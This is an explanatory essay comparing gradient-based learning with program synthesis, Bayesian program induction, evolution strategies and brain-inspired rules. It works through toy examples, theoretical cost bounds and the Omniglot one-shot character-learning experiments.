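# Alternatives to Gradient-Based Learning: Program Synthesis, Probabilistic Programs, Evolution and Active Inference

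## How gradient learning works, and three ways to depart from it

Gradient-based learning is the standard method for building artificial intelligence. Engineers set up a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones. A computer then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. Almost all strong AI systems since 2012, from image classifiers to the language models behind chatbots, have learned this way.

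A minority of researchers want to replace gradient learning. Some favour program synthesis, in which a computer searches for short programs that explain the examples. Others prefer Bayesian inference, which starts with a set of possible explanations and shifts probability towards those that best predict the data. Still others prefer evolution, which randomly varies a population of candidates and keeps the fittest. Two more proposals come from neuroscience: learning rules modelled on the connections between brain cells, and active inference, in which Karl Friston treats perception, learning and action as ways for an agent to reduce its surprise at the world. It is easiest to see how far each proposal departs from gradient learning on a problem small enough to solve by hand.

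### Fitting one number

We can fit the rule y = w·x to a single data point, x = 2 and y = 6. The adjustable number w is a *weight*. If w starts at 1, the rule predicts 2, but the correct answer is 6. Squaring the difference, the usual way to score the mistake, gives a *loss* of 16. For any w, the loss is (2w − 6)².

The *gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Here it is 4(2w − 6), which is −16 at w = 1. The minus sign means that raising w slightly will lower the loss. *Gradient descent* moves the weight in the direction opposite to the gradient, by the size of the gradient times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2.6 and the loss drops from 16 to 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.026. With a step size of 0.25, w would go from 1 to 5, where the loss is again 16, and then back to 1, so the loss would never fall.

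A neural network is the same thing with more weights, arranged in layers so that each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. The update rule stays the same. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead of computing the loss over all the data before each step, which takes far less computation but adds some noise (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025, *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*).

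### Backpropagation and credit assignment

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of a system caused an error, and so which to change. The cause is obvious in a model with one weight but not in a model with millions. *Backpropagation* solves this problem for neural networks.

Suppose we split the single weight into two, u and v, so that y = v·(u·x). Let u = 2 and v = 0.5, which multiply to the same 1 as before. The forward pass computes the middle value, u·x = 4, and the output, 2. The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. The gradient for v is −8 times the middle value, which is −32. The gradient for u is −8 times v times the input, or −8 × 0.5 × 2 = −8. A small change in v therefore affects the loss about four times as much as an equal change in u. Using the −8 from the output for both weights saves computation.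 One forward pass and one backward pass give the exact gradients for all the weights, however many there are.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made backpropagation widely known with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. In their view, it differed from earlier procedures because the inner layers could create useful new features of the data instead of relying on a person to supply them.

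### The 2012 ImageNet result

The method took another 26 years to become standard. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled photographs. In an annual contest that began in 2010, entrants trained on about 1.2 million images and then sorted test images into 1,000 categories. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among an entrant's five best guesses. Nobody entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and the lowest error rate in those years was 25.8%.

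In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the only deep network in the ImageNet contest, later called AlexNet. It had 60 million weights, and training it by gradient descent took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. Its error was 16.4%, or 15.3% for the version that also used extra ImageNet pictures, about ten points better than the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), written by the contest's organisers, calls this a turning point. The vast majority of entries used deep networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% by 2017, against roughly 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

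The contest settled less than its fame suggests. It compared learned image features with the hand-designed ones that the older systems mostly relied on, and did not test gradient descent against evolution or program search. Yann LeCun had already trained a smaller network of much the same design with backpropagation in 1989, but by 2012 there was far more data and the chips were far faster.

### The same problem without calculus

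If nobody can work out the derivative at w = 1, perhaps because the system is a black box, one can still estimate it by trying two nearby values. At w = 1.1 the loss is 14.44, and at w = 0.9 it is 17.64. The difference is −3.2 over a distance of 0.2, which gives a slope of −16, the same as calculus gave. (The match is exact because this loss curve is a parabola. For most curves it would be close.) García Fernández and colleagues point out that this procedure needs two evaluations for every weight, so a network of AlexNet's size would need 120 million of them for a single step. *Evolution strategies* reduce the number of evaluations by perturbing all the weights at random at once, scoring many such versions and moving towards the better ones. The resulting estimate of the gradient gets noisier as the number of weights grows.

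Program search does not use a weight. Suppose the programming language contains only the input x and the plus sign, and the search tries programs from shortest to longest. On the input 2, the program x returns 2, x + x returns 4, and x + x + x returns 6, which is the target, so the search stops. It did not use the fact that the second program came closer than the first. (Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutating and recombining the better ones, would have used it.) The answer is exact and easy to read, but it depends heavily on the language. If the language also includes the number 4, the search reaches x + 4 first, which fits the data point too but predicts 14 instead of 30 for an input of 10. Designers of such systems put much of their knowledge of the problem into small purpose-built languages of this kind, called *domain-specific languages*.

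A Bayesian learner begins with a list of candidate values for w, here 1, 2 and 3, and a *prior*, the probability it gives each before seeing any data. A uniform prior gives each a third. If measurements are free of error, the point (2, 6) rules out w = 1 and w = 2, and w = 3 gets probability 1. If they are noisy, say with bell-shaped errors of standard deviation 2, the same point leaves the three candidates with about 8%, 35% and 57%. Adding a second point, (3, 9), changes these to 0.1%, 16% and 83%. The learner doesn't need the first point again, because the probabilities already reflect it. If the true value were 3.5, the learner would never find it, however much data it saw, because 3.5 was not on the list.

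### Estimated-gradient, non-gradient and hybrid

These solutions differ in whether they use the gradient, −16, or an estimate of it. *Estimated-gradient learning* avoids backpropagation but still follows an approximation of the gradient, as in the solution that compared two trial values. *Non-gradient learning* follows no gradient, exact or estimated, as in the list of programs and the Bayesian update. A *hybrid system* uses a gradient-trained network to guide or perform part of a search that is not itself gradient-based. On the toy problem, a network trained on thousands of earlier puzzles might propose x + x + x immediately, and an ordinary check would then confirm it.

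| Family | Method | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program synthesis | Enumeration; genetic programming | Non-gradient |
| Program synthesis | Search in which a trained network or language model proposes programs | Hybrid |
| Bayesian program induction | Exact updating over a set of programs | Non-gradient; hybrid once a trained network suggests the programs |
| Evolution of neural networks | Evolution strategies | Estimated-gradient |
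| Evolution of neural networks | Genetic algorithms; NEAT, which evolves a network's wiring as well as its weights | Non-gradient |
| Rules modelled on the brain | Feedback alignment; predictive coding | Estimated-gradient |
| Rules modelled on the brain | Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together | Non-gradient |
| Active inference | Bayesian updating of a model of objects and their motion | Non-gradient |

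Many proposals that sound like replacements for gradients keep them in some form. Evolution strategies are the clearest case, since their update converges on an approximation of the gradient. EGGROLL, a recent variant for adjusting language models without backpropagation, follows a filtered version of the gradient on average, according to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026). Feedback alignment sends the error back through random connections, which still yields a rough gradient signal. Ndea, founded by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzle benchmarks, plans to combine deep learning with program synthesis, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*.

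A system's name doesn't reliably indicate its class. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, make this point with spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. A spiking network trained with a smoothed stand-in for the derivative is an estimated-gradient learner, but the same network follows no gradient if training adjusts each connection according to the timing of pulses on either side. Of the 32 pairings of network type and learning rule they sorted, 16 used gradients of a single overall objective, 7 used approximate or indirectly computed gradients, and 9 used local rules or other objectives. These counts cover only the pairings they chose and don't measure how common each category is in the literature.

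### The complaint against gradient learning

Researchers who favor different alternatives make similar complaints about gradient learning. They say it needs too much data, forgets old skills when it learns new ones, and stores what it knows in a form nobody can read. *AXIOM* (Heins and colleagues, 2025), an active-inference paper, argues that deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and reward, uses data poorly compared with people, who start with basic expectations about objects. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024), which builds systems on a theory of the brain's cortex, stresses that humans learn quickly and continuously, with no long and expensive training phase. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025), from the same school, lists efficient and continual learning among deep learning's major unsolved challenges. *Neurosymbolic Program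 Synthesis* (Chaudhuri) adds that neural networks are opaque and cannot reuse parts as ordinary software does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), by researchers with roots in neuroevolution, compares the inside of a conventionally trained network to "spaghetti code", with the same idea copied in several places and unrelated ideas tangled together.

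The toy rule reproduces this forgetting if we add a second weight, b, so that y = w·x + b. It starts at w = 3 and b = 0, which fits the point (2, 6). If we then train it only on a new point, (1, 1), gradient descent lowers both weights equally until the new point fits, at w = 2 and b = −1. The prediction for x = 2 falls from 6 to 3. Setting w = 5 and b = −4 would have fitted both points, but the updates did not lead there because the old point was no longer in the training data.

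It is less clear whether gradient descent itself is to blame. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied networks that compute the V-shaped function y = |x|. They repeatedly trained each network on only the right half of the V, towards a different slope and back again, then checked the untrained left half. Networks built by hand to encode the symmetry once forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch, though both received ordinary gradient updates. Too large a jump in slope still broke the symmetry. The best-protected networks were also either built by hand or bred by people picking images they liked, so the method is far from ready for large models. The results still suggest that the fault may lie in how a network organises information. Kumar and colleagues likewise caution that their evidence comes from a toy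 domain, and that evolution aimed at one fixed target probably produces the same tangles.

### What each kind of evidence can decide

Theory can establish how much computation a method needs under stated assumptions. If a procedure requires two evaluations per weight, better engineering cannot reduce that number. Experiments are needed to find out whether real problems satisfy a theorem's assumptions. A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, which let Lehman and Stanley separate the effect of a network's organisation from that of its learning rule. Such experiments tend to be small. Heins and colleagues beat popular reinforcement-learning systems within 10,000 steps of play, but on ten simple games of their own design, and they acknowledge that they have not tried the method on the complicated control tasks usual in the field. Their result is good evidence that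 a learner with the right built-in assumptions can learn quickly, but it doesn't show what happens when the assumptions are wrong.

Scaling studies address that gap by testing larger models and problems. Gradient methods are far ahead here, and Al Mubasher and Awad find that the largest demonstrated scales are concentrated in backpropagation and its close relatives. They also note that part of this lead may be due to hardware, because today's chips are built for the dense, batched arithmetic that backpropagation uses and run sparse local rules poorly. Poor results at scale are therefore stronger evidence against using a method on current hardware than against the idea behind it.

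In an open competition such as ImageNet, all entrants use the same training set and hidden test, so they cannot pick a benchmark that flatters their method. But the results rank whole systems, so they do not show which component made the winner better. They also cover only the methods that people entered. The 2011 ImageNet entries included no deep networks, and someone reading the results might reasonably have concluded that deep networks were not worth trying.

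Working systems show that a method can be useful outside the laboratory, but in a hybrid it is often hard to tell whether the network or the search produced the result, and people seldom write up failed attempts. Company histories are weaker evidence about the methods, because a firm can run out of money with a sound idea or prosper after quietly adopting the technique it set out to replace. These histories are most useful for seeing whether people who staked their careers on an alternative stayed with it.

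## Theory: what learning without gradients costs

According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), the backward pass of backpropagation takes roughly as much computation as evaluating the network once more. Evolution strategies have no backward pass, so they estimate how to change the parameters from evaluations that each return a single number. Program search often gets even less information from each evaluation, only whether the candidate program fits the examples. The extra computation this requires can be calculated for each method.

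### Building a gradient out of random perturbations

Evolution strategies (ES) begin with the current weights, w, of which there are d. The method draws d random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Call this list ε. The method multiplies ε by a small number σ, adds the result to the weights, and measures the loss of the perturbed network, F(w + σε). After n trials with fresh random numbers, the estimate is the average of the perturbations, each weighted by its score:

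estimate = average over the n trials of F(w + σε) × ε / σ

For small σ the loss is nearly linear in the perturbation, so F(w + σε) ≈ F(w) + σ(g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + …), where g₁, g₂ and so on are the true slopes. Multiplying this by ε₁ and dividing by σ gives the estimate for the first weight, which is F(w)ε₁/σ + g₁ε₁² plus cross terms such as g₂ε₁ε₂. Over many draws, ε₁ averages zero, ε₁ε₂ averages zero because the two numbers are independent, and ε₁² averages one, so only g₁ is left. The same cancellation happens for every weight, so the same set of trials can be used to estimate all the slopes.

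The term F(w)ε₁/σ averages zero, but with a loss of 16 and σ = 0.01 it typically varies by 1,600 from one trial to the next. The usual remedy is to test each perturbation in both directions and use half the difference in loss, which cancels the term exactly. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* offers an alternative that subtracts the average score of the other perturbations from each perturbation's score, which takes one evaluation per perturbation instead of two. With the same compute, it halved the squared error of the estimate in transformer layers, the building blocks of language models.

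With a larger σ, the trials reach regions where the straight-line approximation fails. ES then still follows a gradient, but of a smoothed loss, the average of F over the perturbed weights around w. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), which introduced EGGROLL, derives how small σ must be for the smoothing not to matter. The answer depends on d, because moving each of d weights by about σ moves the whole network a distance of about σ√d. With σ = 0.001, that distance is 2.9 for 8.44 million weights and 1,000 for a trillion.

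The theorem requires σ to shrink faster than 1/√d as networks grow, so that the total distance goes to zero. The average ES update then converges to the first-order derivative that backpropagation computes. If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the third and higher odd derivatives can still affect the average update. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit even on a well-behaved cubic function. The loss needs to be smooth only in a small region around the current weights and can have jumps elsewhere. The theorem describes the average over infinitely many perturbations, but a real training step uses n.

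### The error in a single step

The two-weight network y = v·(u·x) had a gradient of −8 for u and −32 for v. Suppose a perturbation changes both weights by the same tiny amount, with a random sign for each. Raising both weights changes the loss at a rate of −40, so the estimate is −40 for each weight. Raising u and lowering v changes it at a rate of +24, so the estimate is 24 for u and −24 for v. The other two sign patterns are the reverse of these and give the same estimates. The two estimates average to exactly −8 for u and −32 for v, but each one misses the true gradient by a distance equal to the gradient's length.

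Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) proved the general formula in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*. With d perturbed weights and n perturbations, each tried in both directions, the average squared error divided by the squared length of the gradient is about (d − 1)/n. The estimate for each weight contains the correct slope plus noise from the slopes of the other d − 1 weights, which are added with random signs. Two weights and one perturbation give 1, as in the example. Bell-curve perturbations give (d + 1)/n, which is nearly the same for large networks.

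| Weights | Perturbations per step | Relative squared error | Length of the error, in gradient lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.44 million | 64 | about 132,000 | about 363 |
| 8.44 million | 1,048,576 | about 8 | about 2.8 |
| 1 trillion | 1,048,576 | about 950,000 | about 980 |

The smaller network is the size that Chaubard and colleagues trained, and 1,048,576 is the largest population that Sarkar and colleagues used. EGGROLL makes such populations practical by building each matrix of perturbations from a few thin vectors instead of drawing every entry separately. This loses little accuracy. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* puts the extra variance at 0.098% for a square matrix 4,096 wide.

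With 8.44 million weights, one step with a relative error of 1 would take about 8.44 million perturbations, or 17 million evaluations. Each evaluation also takes more computation in a larger network, so the computation per step grows with the square of the number of weights. The alternative is to accept the noise and take smaller steps. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, calculated that without further assumptions the largest safe step shrinks to n/(d + n − 1) of its size, where n is the number of perturbations and d is the number of weights. For 64 perturbations and 8.44 million weights, that is about 1/132,000.

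In the worst case, a cleverer algorithm could not get much more out of the same number of function evaluations. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers bowl-shaped functions of limited steepness on a ball of radius 1. A gradient method gets within 0.1 of the minimum of such a function in something like 100 steps, whatever the dimension d. The paper proves that any method that uses only function values, however it chooses its queries, needs about d times as many, up to a logarithmic factor. With a million weights, that is on the order of 100 million evaluations. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) shows that when evaluations are noisy, the number needed grows with d², even if the function is very smooth.

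### Why training can still succeed

Part of the answer is that errors average out over steps. The estimate is right on average, so if the gradient stayed roughly constant, progress along it would grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part would grow only with the square root. With a relative squared error of 132,000, the progress would match the random part in length after 132,000 steps. Training runs of millions of steps are feasible when each step takes little compute.

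The random part also does less harm than its length suggests, because moving a network in a direction where the loss is flat doesn't change the loss. The harm depends on curvature, which Malladi and colleagues measure by the *effective rank*, the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. If 200 directions curve equally and billions of others are flat, the effective rank is 200. They proved that when the effective rank is low, the slowdown depends on it and not on d.

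Malladi and colleagues assume that large language models have a low effective rank, because measuring it directly takes too much computation. The indirect evidence for this is fairly good for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model on a specific task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of directions, each a combination of weights, worked as well as adjusting every weight. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through updates to only 13 parameters. Malladi and colleagues' own experiment is also consistent with a low effective rank. Using one perturbation per step on a model of 13 billion weights, they ran 20,000 steps, against 625 for ordinary fine-tuning, and came within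 1% of its performance or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks. Under the worst-case analysis, training would have been slower by a factor of billions.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned models with billions of weights using only 30 perturbations per step. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that for long stretches of such training all 30 perturbed models did worse than the unperturbed one, yet the weighted average of the perturbations still improved it. In very high dimensions random perturbations have almost the same length, so curvature lowers all 30 scores by a similar amount, and the remaining differences between scores still reflect the slope. Dailey and colleagues calculate that for every unit the model moves in a useful direction, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. More perturbations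 shrink the irrelevant movement, but once it is small enough that curvature no longer matters, adding more has almost no benefit. The method still belongs with estimated-gradient learning, because their analysis splits each update into a part along the gradient and a part that is noise, although they call it a new paradigm different from gradient descent.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues the opposite, that direct ES is ineffective and unstable at this scale. It gives two reasons: random perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the best direction, and repeated steps carry the model far from its trained state. It proposes searching a smaller space instead. The perturbations are indeed nearly perpendicular, but Dailey and colleagues' results suggest that this alone doesn't make direct ES fail. Both positions depend on how few directions matter for the model's performance.

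None of this carries over easily to training from random weights. Malladi and colleagues assume that training has already brought the model close to the task, and Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining needs large populations. One remedy is to reduce d. SOMA, designed by Chaubard and colleagues, does this by splitting a network into N equal parts that train on separate losses, which cuts the relative error to about 1/N of what it was.

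### The cost of searching for programs

With 100 building blocks, there are 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, programs of length 5 and 10²⁰ of length 10. At a million programs a second, trying them all takes under three hours for length 5 and about three million years for length 10.

A guide that narrows the choice to 3 blocks at each step leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 programs of length 10, which a computer checks in a fraction of a second. But the right block must be among the 3 every time. If the probability of that is 90% at each step, the search keeps the correct program only about 35% of the time. The number of programs also still grows exponentially with length, and at length 40 it is again about 10¹⁹.

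*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) introduces *Levin tree search*, which never discards a partial program. A guide gives each option a probability, and the search explores partial programs in order of their length divided by the probability of the whole path. The number of expansions needed to find a solution is at most this ratio for the solution itself. If the guide gives the right block a probability of one half at each of 10 steps, the search is guaranteed to succeed within 10 × 2¹⁰, or 10,240, expansions. With an uninformed guide that gives every block a probability of 1%, the limit rises to 10²¹. The guarantee therefore depends mostly on the quality of the guide, and a good guide is usually a neural network trained by gradient descent, as in DreamCoder, which trains its network on programs it has already found.

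Results from guided search fit this arithmetic. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) reports that early neural guidance made search about ten times faster, which adds only half a block of program length in a language of 100 blocks. According to *Experiments with a PCCoder extension* (2019), an influential early system found programs of up to 5 instructions, and its approach was feasible up to 8. In *CrossBeam*, Shi, Dai and colleagues (2022) still wrote that guided searches quickly become intractable as programs get longer.

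### Preferring short programs

Many programs fit any given set of examples, so a learner also needs a way to choose among them. The standard choice is a prior that halves a program's probability for every extra bit of length. A program of 10 bits then starts out 1,024 times as probable as one of 20 bits. Ray Solomonoff turned this into a complete theory of prediction, which combines the predictions of every program that agrees with the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) recounts the main result, that the total expected error, even over an endless sequence of predictions, stays below a constant proportional to the length of the shortest program that describes the true source.

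*Minimum description length* is a practical relative of this idea. It selects the hypothesis that minimises the total bits needed to state the hypothesis and then the data with its help. Suppose 1,000 binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 except for three errors. Listing all the digits takes 1,000 bits. A rule for alternating might take 40 bits, and 10 bits are enough to give the position of each error, for a total of 70. A rule that also captured the errors would be preferable only if it took fewer than 70 bits.

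Finding the shortest program is undecidable in general, because some candidates run forever and no procedure can always identify them. *Levin search* avoids this problem by running all programs in parallel and giving each program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time. It checks each output and stops at the first correct one. If an l-bit program solves the problem in t steps, the search takes about 2ˡ × t steps. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the search takes about a second to find a 20-bit program that runs in 1,000 steps, and about 36 years to find a 50-bit program with the same running time.

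Levin search is still optimal in the sense theorists use, because the factor 2ˡ does not depend on the size of the problem. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, points out that this notion of optimality ignores constant factors, and infers that people must have efficient guessing methods built in. Marcus Hutter found an algorithm that reduces the factor to 5, but it adds a constant that *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes as even larger.

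### Summing over every hypothesis

Exact Bayesian inference has a similar computational problem. The updated probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the probability it gives the data, divided by the sum of that product over all hypotheses. With three candidate values for w, the sum has three terms. With programs of length 10, it has 10²⁰, and with a network of just 100 weights, each limited to 10 possible values, it has 10¹⁰⁰. With Solomonoff's prior, no computer can evaluate the sum exactly.

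Comparing two known hypotheses is easy because the sum over all hypotheses is the same for both and cancels. It is harder to find good hypotheses and to make predictions that average over all the possible ones. Exact answers are possible when there are few hypotheses, or when the distributions have a form that lets algebra replace the sum, such as normally distributed quantities that are added together. Otherwise, practitioners approximate the updated distribution by drawing samples from it or fitting a simpler distribution to it. The fitting usually uses gradient descent.

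### Where gradients are missing or useless

All these comparisons assume that a usable gradient exists. A program can't be partway between a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so the choice between them has no derivative. A pass-or-fail score has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Suppose the score is 1 when w exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. At w = 2.9, gradient descent does not move. With σ = 0.1, about 16% of the perturbed copies in ES land above 3, and the smoothed score has a slope of about 2.4, which ES can follow. At w = 2, a copy would have to land ten standard deviations out, so in practice ES gets no signal either.

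Malladi and colleagues used a forward-only method to train a language model of 350 million weights directly on accuracy, the share of correct answers. On one question-sorting task, accuracy rose from 32.0% to 68.6%. The same method reached 94.3% when it used the usual smooth loss, which also gave better results on the other four tasks they tested. When an objective has a good differentiable substitute, training on the substitute is therefore likely to work better.

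The case for learning without gradients is stronger on long tasks with a single reward at the end. Reinforcement learning explores by varying a model's actions and must then work out which of them earned the reward. Qiu and colleagues cite an analysis in which the exploration needed grows with the fourth power of the task's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. Perturbing the weights instead avoids that growth, but in the same analysis the exploration needed grows with the square of the number of weights.

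Hardware can also make gradient-based training impractical. Backpropagation stores intermediate results from the forward pass, and in Malladi and colleagues' tests it needed up to 12 times as much memory as running the model. A graphics card with 80 gigabytes could run a model with 30 billion weights but could fine-tune only one with 2.7 billion using backpropagation. On chips that store weights as small whole numbers, a small gradient step rounds to zero unless the trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights. ES can train a model in the number format it will run in, and Sarkar and colleagues used it to pretrain a language model made entirely of 8-bit integers.

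Program search works well with very little data for a different reason. Suppose each output is one of 1,000 values and a wrong program matches each example only by luck, one time in 1,000. Four examples then reduce 10¹⁰ programs of length 5 to an expected 0.01 wrong programs, and eight examples are ample for length 10. This estimate is optimistic because real wrong programs often resemble the right one. Doubling the program length doubles the number of examples needed but squares the computation. Program search needs few examples but a lot of computation, so it suits puzzles with three examples much better than a trillion words of text.

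### What the bounds leave out

A lower bound describes the hardest problem in a class. Zhang and colleagues derived theirs from functions with a minimum hidden among random directions, which are very different from the loss of a pretrained language model. Upper bounds may be too optimistic, since they hold only under assumptions, such as low effective rank, that nobody can check on the largest models.

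The bounds also apply to the number of evaluations, not to running time. Malladi and colleagues needed many more steps than backpropagation, but at 30 billion weights each step was 7.74 times faster and the whole run took half the GPU-hours, a figure they attribute partly to their implementation. A more accurate gradient also doesn't guarantee a better model. With a fixed amount of computation, Chaubard and colleagues got the same final loss from an undivided network with 64 perturbations per step as with 1,024, because using 1,024 left time for far fewer steps.

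The count of 10²⁰ for program search assumes a fixed language. If someone adds two blocks that each replace five old ones, the 10-block program becomes a 2-block program, and a search through 102 × 102 = 10,404 candidates finds it.

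## Concept-learning experiments: Bayesian program induction

A person who sees one unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can usually recognise another, point out its parts and sketch a variant. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) tried to explain this ability in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. Fitting a more complicated model normally takes more data, yet people form rich concepts from a single example, so they must rely on prior knowledge. In this account, people assume that concepts are made of reusable parts, that some process in the world put those parts together, and that new concepts vary in much the same ways as familiar ones.

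A number game that Tenenbaum studied in the 1990s shows why a few examples can be enough to learn a concept. Suppose someone draws 30, 33, 24 and 21 at random from an unknown set of numbers between 1 and 100. If the set contains all 100 numbers, the chance of those four draws is (1/100)⁴. If it contains only the 33 multiples of 3, the chance is (1/33)⁴, about 84 times as high. The learner needs no examples of numbers outside the set, but "multiples of 3" must already be among its hypotheses.

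### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program makes random choices, so each run can give a different result and the program as a whole defines a probability distribution. For example, a program might pick a loaded die 1% of the time and a fair one otherwise, then roll it three times. The loaded die lands on six half the time. To estimate how probable the loaded die is after three sixes, we can run the program a million times and keep only the runs that produced three sixes. About 1,250 of these will have used the loaded die and 4,583 the fair one, so the probability is about 21%.

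This method throws away 99.4% of the runs, and would throw away nearly all of them if the data were an image. *Importance sampling* keeps every run but weights each by the probability it gives the data. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* starts from one run and repeatedly alters its random choices, mostly accepting changes that make the whole run more probable. *Sequential Monte Carlo* suits data that arrive one item at a time. It keeps a small set of hypotheses, called particles, reweights them after each observation, copies the probable ones and drops the others. Search methods look for a few highly probable explanations and use them in place of the full distribution.

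*Variational methods* fit a simpler distribution, such as a bell curve, to the true one, usually by gradient descent. Stan and Pyro, two widely used toolkits, compute the derivatives automatically, and Stan's default sampler also uses them. So a Bayesian model can depend on gradients even if it contains no neural network.

### From pen strokes to a new character

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), the system that Lake and colleagues built, represents a handwritten character as a probabilistic program for drawing it. The program for a new kind of character comes from four steps:

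1. Draw the number of pen strokes at random, and for each stroke the number of smaller movements, which brief pauses of the pen separate.
2. Pick each movement from a library of basic pen actions, with probabilities that depend on the movement before it.
3. Draw the size and exact curve of each movement.
4. Choose where each stroke starts: independently of the earlier strokes, or at the beginning, at the end or somewhere along one of them.

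A capital T might consist of a horizontal stroke and a vertical one that starts along it. To draw it, the program adds small errors in hand movement, shifts and stretches the whole figure, and inks the pixels with some randomness. Drawings of the T therefore differ slightly but share the same strokes and relations between them.

BPL estimates its probabilities from a background set of 964 characters in 30 alphabets, which includes both images and recordings of the pen's movements. The set shows how many strokes characters tend to have, which movements follow which, and how much two drawings of the same character usually differ. The last of these lets BPL generalise from one example because it indicates which differences to ignore.

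BPL must infer the strokes of a new character from its image alone. It first uses fast methods to propose several programs, each describing a way a pen could have traced the ink. It then improves the most promising ones with numerical optimisation and local search, and uses a handful of the best to approximate the full distribution over programs. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, BPL refits each of these programs to it and computes the log probability of the second image given the first. In one illustration, the correct match scored −646, and two other characters scored −1,276 and −1,794.

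### The Omniglot experiment

Lake and colleagues tested BPL on Omniglot, a dataset they had collected of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In the classification test, a participant saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet in someone else's handwriting. Guessing would give an error rate of 95%. The error rate was 4.5% for forty people recruited online, 3.3% for BPL, 13.5% for a deep convolutional network of the type that had won ImageNet, and 8.0% for a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images match. The human error rate is an upper bound, since participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

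The networks learned from images only, whereas BPL also had the pen recordings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the learning method. The experiments that removed parts of BPL are more informative. Its error rate rose to 11.0% without the learned knowledge of how drawings of a character vary, and to 14.0% when it was limited to one stroke per character. Lake and colleagues also cut the background set to five alphabets, which is closer to what most people know. With two such sets, BPL's error rates were still only 4.3% and 4.0%, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%.

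Nine people each drew a new example of a character they had seen once, and BPL drew nine of its own. Judges who saw the two sets side by side correctly picked BPL's 52% of the time, where chance was 50%, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When judges watched films of the strokes, they identified BPL's 59% of the time. When the task was to invent a new character for an unfamiliar alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time, and when it was to invent one from nothing, they were right 51% of the time.

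*Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) points out that these judgements don't measure how varied a machine's drawings are, so near-copies could pass. Lake and colleagues did show nine drawings at a time, which made a lack of variety easier to notice.

### Neural networks on Omniglot since 2015

When Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed progress in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), the published error rates of many neural networks were near or below the human rate, but most of the networks had been tested on an easier version of the task. Researchers had begun drawing the 20 candidates from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart, and had quadrupled the number of training characters by counting rotated copies as new characters. When Lake and colleagues retrained one of the leading methods, prototypical networks, on the original task, its error rose from 4.0% to 13.7%.

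Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, then closed the gap on the original task with 30 alphabets. Their network compares the parts of two images using attention, the mechanism behind language models, and had a 2.5% error rate without extra training characters. They also report a perfect score, but only by assuming that each of the 20 test images shows a different character, so that a confident match for one image rules out that character for the others.

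| Classification errors | Original task, 30 alphabets | Original task, 5 alphabets | Rotated characters added | Different alphabets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 4.5% | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Convolutional network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
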